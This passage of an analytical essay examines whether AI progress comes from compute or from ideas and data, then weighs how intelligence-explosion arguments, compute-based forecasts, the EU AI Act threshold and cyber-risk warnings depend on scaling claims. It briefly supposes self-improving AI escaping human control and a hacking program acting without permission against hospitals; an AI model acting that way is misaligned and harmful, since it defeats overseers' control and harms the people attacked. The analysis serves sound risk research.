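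The paper then compares transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to transformers. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contribute 2.6, which multiply to a total of about 3,400. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla balance, whose benefits come at large scale, make up 88% of the gain when it is measured logarithmically.

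This is a long extrapolation. The biggest LSTM in the experiment had about 20 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But their point about measurement doesn't depend on the exact numbers. They consider a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

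For someone with a fixed amount of compute, progress has therefore been slower than the headline rates suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates, very roughly, that efficiency at 10¹⁸ operations has doubled every 13 months instead of 8, and that almost all of the gain came from the transformer.

Finding ideas also takes compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers review past advances and report that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or answering customers. The earlier comparison separated money for chips from money for research, but a good part of the research money buys chips.

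Sutskever has a reasonable answer to this. He told Patel in November 2025 that research needs some compute but not the largest amount anyone has, and pointed out that the inventors of the transformer used between 8 and 64 processors. Perhaps people can often come up with a good idea using a small computer but need a large one to learn how good it is. That would still favour companies with many chips, because they can't learn from small experiments which of a hundred promising ideas to keep.

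### Data

Ho thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and credits the best argument for this to Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different. The training text changed much more. Developers once used web pages almost as they found them, and now they filter, rewrite and supplement them.

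*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the gains from newer text and newer model recipes with those from more compute. Small models were trained on combinations of the publicly known recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025, then scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and replacing the recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times. Replacing both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute, or 1.57 times a year, so the two gains overlapped somewhat.

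A fifteenfold gain in six years is much slower than a threefold gain each year, partly because the models were tiny. Patel and Han expect many improvements to matter more at large scale, though careful selection of text may matter less there, since a large network can train on mediocre text without much harm. They also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of that work kept larger training runs from breaking down, which made more compute usable but would barely register as an efficiency gain in a small experiment.

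Better data can come from a general method. The 2019 collection consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For the 2025 collection, a program trained to predict which text would improve a model's results selected the text. Nobody had to specify what good chemistry or good grammar looks like, so Sutton could approve of this use of learning.

Another general technique is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency exclude it too, so they credit ideas with some progress that came from the teacher's compute.

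AI companies spend heavily on expert-made training material, presumably because they can't get the same skills by adding chips. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes researchers laboriously finding or generating data for one task at a time, such as writing in a particular programming language or discussing a niche in health care or finance. Patel has described practice environments that involve hundreds of experts for each skill. According to Epoch AI, Surge AI, a supplier of human-made data, has had over $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

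### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. From late 2024, developers used it to produce "reasoning models" such as o1. This substantially changed the economics of training. Every earlier GPT had used far more training compute than its predecessor, but Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding.

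Epoch AI explains this with rough, illustrative costs. Training GPT-4.5 to predict text (pre-training) might have cost $200 million, and everything afterwards (post-training) $2 million. Tripling the post-training with the new techniques would have cost another $4 million and improved the model at least as much as tripling the pre-training for another $400 million. By the same estimate, $2 million of the new post-training could make up for cutting the pre-training from $200 million to $20 million. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size as well, but that would have taken more experiments and more data, and competition left too little time for that.

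The episode is strong evidence that the largest training run does not always produce the best model, but weaker evidence against compute as a way to raise ability. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, with a larger share going to experiments.

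This advantage also couldn't last. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that starts at 1% of the pre-training budget equals it after eight months, and tripling it then means adding twice the pre-training budget, compared with 2% of it at the start. We should expect this pattern with a neglected input, since the first few increases bring high returns and later ones bring returns closer to those of other inputs.

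### More compute at the time of answering

A reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers. Users can turn reasoning on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives its scores on the ten-benchmark index as 50 with reasoning and 41 without. The nine extra points came from letting the same model write more before answering. On several benchmarks, accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time the length of the text is multiplied by a constant, so each gain requires more additional text than the last.

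Most efficiency estimates count only training compute, so they leave out the compute needed to run the model. MIRI's post compares two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart and finds that the newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model was also more expensive to use because it wrote many more tokens per answer, so part of its apparent efficiency came from shifting compute from training to use. The added expense would be hardly noticeable to a customer who asks one question, but significant for a company that answers a billion questions a day.

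Scores also depend on the harness. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, whose score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when it got a better memory, although its training hadn't changed. Somebody who saw only the two scores might have attributed the difference to a much bigger model. Ho and colleagues warn that test conditions often differ from those in which people use the product.

### Which of these count against Sutton

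Sutton objects only to researchers building their knowledge of a field into AI systems, so gains from inputs other than compute don't necessarily contradict his argument.

| Input | Example | What it mostly is |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | GPT-4.5 | compute |
| New network designs | the transformer | a general idea that makes more compute useful |
| Automatic selection of text | the 2025 collection that Patel and Han used | a general idea |
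| Expert-made tasks and answers | practice environments for finance | domain-specific knowledge |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-5 | a general idea that uses compute, though its tasks may be domain-specific |
| Longer reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | compute, once somebody has trained the model to use it |
| Harnesses | Astra's memory | a general idea, unless people write the harness for one field |

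Most of the table supports Sutton's view. Reinforcement learning is his own field, and longer reasoning resembles the search he praises. But the table is evidence against the stronger view that only compute matters, because general ideas appear in four of its seven rows.

Expert-made material is the main difficulty for Sutton's account. If he is right, each new skill should take less expert labour as models grow, until a general method learns the skill with little help. If developers have a hundred times the compute in ten years and still need hundreds of experts for every profession, as they would in the contingent world, his lesson will have failed for a large part of human work. We can't tell from today's spending on experts which will happen, because Sutton predicts that such work helps at first.

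### Arguments over the limits of scaling

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, which would have been a disaster for OpenAI. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each GPT being about a hundred times the size of the one before. To many people, the two releases looked like proof that scaling had stopped working.

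*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* makes a good case that pre-training still works. Meta released eight Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods can't have improved much in that time, so the models show fairly cleanly how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, which had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did as well as an extension of that curve predicts, or slightly better. Its reception was disappointing because developers had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement, which made additional pre-training poor value for the moment.

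Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argues more generally that extra scale brings diminishing returns and that compute is an unreliable guide to ability. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the next year. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama on more than four times as much text, so by the usual rule of thumb Falcon had only about five times the compute. Ranking the two models by compute would still have put the weaker one first.

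Believers in scaling can accept diminishing returns, since their own formulas include them. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 points of capability, whether it raises the cost from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion. The dispute is over whether returns from the alternatives diminish more slowly. GPT-5 suggests that they sometimes do for a year or two, but the rapid growth of post-training suggests that the alternatives then become expensive too.

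Sutskever, who is more doubtful, told Patel that making today's systems a hundred times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He thinks the field needs new ideas about how models generalise from what they have learned. LeCun proposes replacing language models with systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. Both hope for a better general method, which would presumably also improve with compute. If either is right, companies that put everything into larger language models will have wasted a lot of money, as Sutton expects.

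Data may run short before chips do. Patel and Han point out that most of the collections they tested are selections from one stock of web pages, and that selection can improve a fixed stock only so far. They haven't tested how well synthetic text can extend it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the fear that training AI for every job will require millions of recorded examples of each, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow very fast progress but not stop it. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because the companies that know how well synthetic data works don't publish their results.

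In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the shift away from larger training runs would be temporary, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was about to bring many more chips into use, and post-training was becoming too large a part of the budget to keep growing so fast unless the rest grew too. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later. OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute of its models, so its customers can see that Astra is much better than GPT-5 but can't tell how much of the improvement came from more compute.

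## Which arguments about AI risk need which claim

Whether Astra's improvement came from more compute or from better ideas matters much more to some arguments about AI risk than to others. People argue that AI could improve itself in a runaway process, forecast powerful AI from trends in compute, write laws that apply above a certain amount of compute, and warn about particular abilities such as breaking into computers. Rejecting the measurement claim or the scaling claim would weaken only some of these arguments.

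### Steroids in a box

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander illustrates an intelligence explosion with a deliberately dull example. Someone puts steroids in a box with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Whoever opens it can take the steroids and become even stronger. The example requires only that at some level of strength, a person can do something that makes them stronger still.

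With one box, the explosion ends after one dose. With more boxes, whether it continues depends on how quickly the lids get tighter. Suppose the first lid takes 100 units of strength to open and every dose adds 10 units. If each lid takes 8 units more than the last, a person who starts with 100 units can open all of them. If each takes 12 more, that person has 110 units after the first dose, needs 112 for the second lid, and gets stuck. In AI research, the lids correspond to discoveries that become harder to make, and the doses to the extra research ability that each discovery provides.

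The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on how AI systems become more capable. When Alexander applies it to AI, he imagines a system that designs better chips, which let people build larger systems. That version needs the weak scaling claim, because the chips have to make the next system more capable. But a system could also invent a better learning algorithm or write better training material, so an explosion could happen even if buying more chips were a poor way to raise ability.

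Arguing that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous requires a further premise. For example, Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". That is a claim about control, and neither the measurement claim nor the scaling claim supports it.

### An explosion in a bundle of abilities

A commenter on the "football quotient" post disagreed with the critic of 2023 about how much the argument weakens if people speak only of separate abilities. He usually presents the argument as if intelligence were a single number, but he thinks it is only slightly weaker for a bundle of abilities.

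An economic model supports him on the feedback itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow capability, which helps to improve AI algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capability appears in the paper's condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms. A system could be useless at law and medicine and still help to design a better successor, which would help to design the next one.

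If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, it is harder to conclude that the resulting AI would surpass people at nearly everything. Better algorithms might quickly improve programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while other abilities could not improve until someone collected the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues consider this uneven acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still spread to other abilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way to learn new skills from very few examples.

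Skill at AI research is also a bundle of separate skills. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal compute, and AI systems can improve only one. Even if they make that process a thousand times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until something improves the other process. So "slightly weaker" seems right about whether the idea of an explosion is coherent, but may overstate how far one would go.

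### How strong the feedback is

Whether an intelligence explosion is likely, and not just coherent, depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for progress to keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. Even fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of new discoveries might grow faster than the systems' abilities.

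Their condition for it is

return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

The points are ECI points. The return to research compares how fast algorithmic efficiency grows with how fast research inputs grow. The paper assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The last factor is 6.5, because a model's ECI rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of 2.72, and the paper assumes that efficiency helps as much as compute does. The research gain per point must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each added point must make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

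The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, a one-point improvement eventually leads to a further 0.56 points, which lead to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. At the 15% threshold, the successive gains would stop shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

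This conclusion could easily change with better data. Replacing the threefold figure with Ho's guess, cited in the paper, that efficiency grows tenfold each year lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The substitution is somewhat unfair, because research inputs have probably also grown faster in the period that Ho's guess covers. But the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper, and a twofold gain would lower the 9% to 4% per point. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably helped research more than the earlier ones.

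Two of the people who wrote the paper work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In their note, *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Current evidence on what AI systems discover by themselves is less dramatic. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and so far agents have mostly found the easy improvements.

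One place to look for improvements that are harder to find is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, or about 4% per improvement on average. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions.

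The calculation also holds training compute fixed, so it describes an explosion driven by ideas. Such an explosion faces an obstacle if ideas help only with more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for some of the largest past gains. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula: capability equals the smaller of efficiency and compute, multiplied by compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Anyone who thinks compute explains nearly all progress should therefore expect a self-improving AI to spend much of its time waiting for chips. It could earn money to buy them, but Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic feedback to be slower.

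### Forecasts from trends in compute

Forecasts based on compute depend on more of the scaling claim than the explosion argument does. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which Alexander reviewed in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AGI and how quickly developers' effective compute was growing, then calculated when they would have enough.

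Cotra estimated the required computation by taking a weighted average of several guesses. One started from the computation a human brain performs. Another, 10⁴⁵ operations, covered the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. The highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, and Alexander notes that using only the human-brain guess, for tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the answer.

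This argument needs the weak scaling claim, since more compute has to keep raising ability over an enormous range. It doesn't need the strong one, because effective compute counts better algorithms as well as chips. It also needs to map compute to ability, but only at the point where a system becomes an AGI. If that mapping is wrong, a forecaster could be right about every trend and still be wrong about the date.

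Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, which most forecasters now consider too late. Her model and a later version by Tom Davidson projected that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, while figures from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7 times. The projections for spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which was projected to rise by about 30% a year but rose by about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Matching AlexNet was an easy goal by then, and efficiency seems to improve much faster on hard tasks.

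Such an error matters a lot for large increases in effective compute. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030. The forecast had been too slow mainly because it assumed too little progress from ideas, which counts against using it to show that only compute matters.

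Alexander says the forecast's premises have held up impressively, which is fair for the smooth trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist, had objected that a new paradigm would probably make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks nothing so drastic has happened, although reasoning models bent one of the trends upward in 2024. But the mapping isn't tested by showing that the corrected date matches what people in the field now expect, because the date and the expectations could both be wrong. A reader of his review also doubted that correcting one number would have fixed the original forecast. The reader suggested that a forecaster under social pressure might have adjusted other numbers until the date looked reasonable again.

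### The compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text.

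The threshold now has consequences, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026), left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

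A rule of this kind requires compute to track dangerous ability well enough to sort models into two groups. It doesn't require intelligence to have a scale, or compute to be the best way to raise intelligence. Compute is practical for this purpose because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but can test what a model can do only once there is a model to test.

Efficiency gains weaken the link between training compute and capability. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can match a three-year-old model with a twenty-seventh of its compute, so a model trained now with about 3.7 × 10²³ operations would match one trained with 10²⁵ in 2023. It could be as capable as the models the rule was meant to cover and still fall far below the threshold. Longer reasoning and better harnesses cause a similar problem, since both raise capability without adding training compute.

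Meanwhile, as training budgets grow, many models that are no longer exceptional exceed the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Raising it would exempt ordinary large models, but also more small and efficient ones. No single threshold can solve both problems once models trained with equal compute differ widely in ability.

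The Act doesn't depend entirely on the compute threshold. Its basic criterion is "high impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. This is unfortunate, because the Commission will need those criteria more if compute becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

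### A single dangerous ability

A warning that an AI system can attack computer networks depends on neither the measurement claim nor the scaling claim. Suppose a program can only find and exploit weaknesses in hospital networks. If it gets into one network in fifty, a criminal who runs it against 10,000 hospitals will get into about 200. The harm to those hospitals is the same whether or not the program could also pass a law exam, and whether its developers built it with an enormous training run or a clever search method.

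The warning is correct only if the program works on real networks as well as in tests, someone uses it (or it acts without permission), and the defenders are too slow to repair the weaknesses. Security experts can investigate these premises without a theory of intelligence.

The two claims matter when people extend the warning. People who expect a model to be good at cyber attack because it did well at mathematics and programming are relying on a correlation between abilities. Expecting the next model to be more dangerous because it will use ten times the compute depends on the weak scaling claim. If progress accelerates only on tasks with checkable answers, cyber skills might improve faster than general ability, since a computer can often check whether an attack has worked.

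### Two mistaken reassurances

If scaling failed, new ideas could still make AI more capable, so the failure would not justify some people's conclusion that AI will be safe. It would mainly undermine forecasts and laws that depend on compute. By Epoch's figures, effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year, because actual compute grew 3.6 times and efficiency about 3 times. If actual compute stopped growing and efficiency kept its pace, a trillionfold increase in effective compute would take about 25 years instead of 12. The delay might be even longer, because researchers need compute to test ideas, but progress would not stop permanently.

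If extra compute no longer raised ability at all, using compute more efficiently would not help either, and progress would require a different kind of method, which is roughly what LeCun hopes to find. The world could be safer if progress depended on such a discovery, because it might never come, but people would also have less warning, because a new idea is harder to anticipate than the construction of a data centre.

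The lack of a single scale for intelligence is a good reason to reject a graph on which AI passes "human level" on a particular day, or a claim that a machine will be a thousand times smarter than we are. Some people also conclude from it that AI will be safe, but the lack of a scale doesn't limit how good a system can become at any one thing.

A reassuring conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) makes this point about Chollet's case against an explosion, saying that people shouldn't accept invalid arguments that an explosion is impossible, even if it is. Someone who has good evidence that research returns are diminishing, or that a network's defences are sound, can use that evidence directly.

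Safety is also harder to establish if abilities are separate, because a regulator can then learn little about any particular danger from a general score, and someone has to test for each danger individually. A general score is much more useful if abilities correlate strongly, since a model that does badly on a broad set of tests is then probably bad at cyberattacks too.
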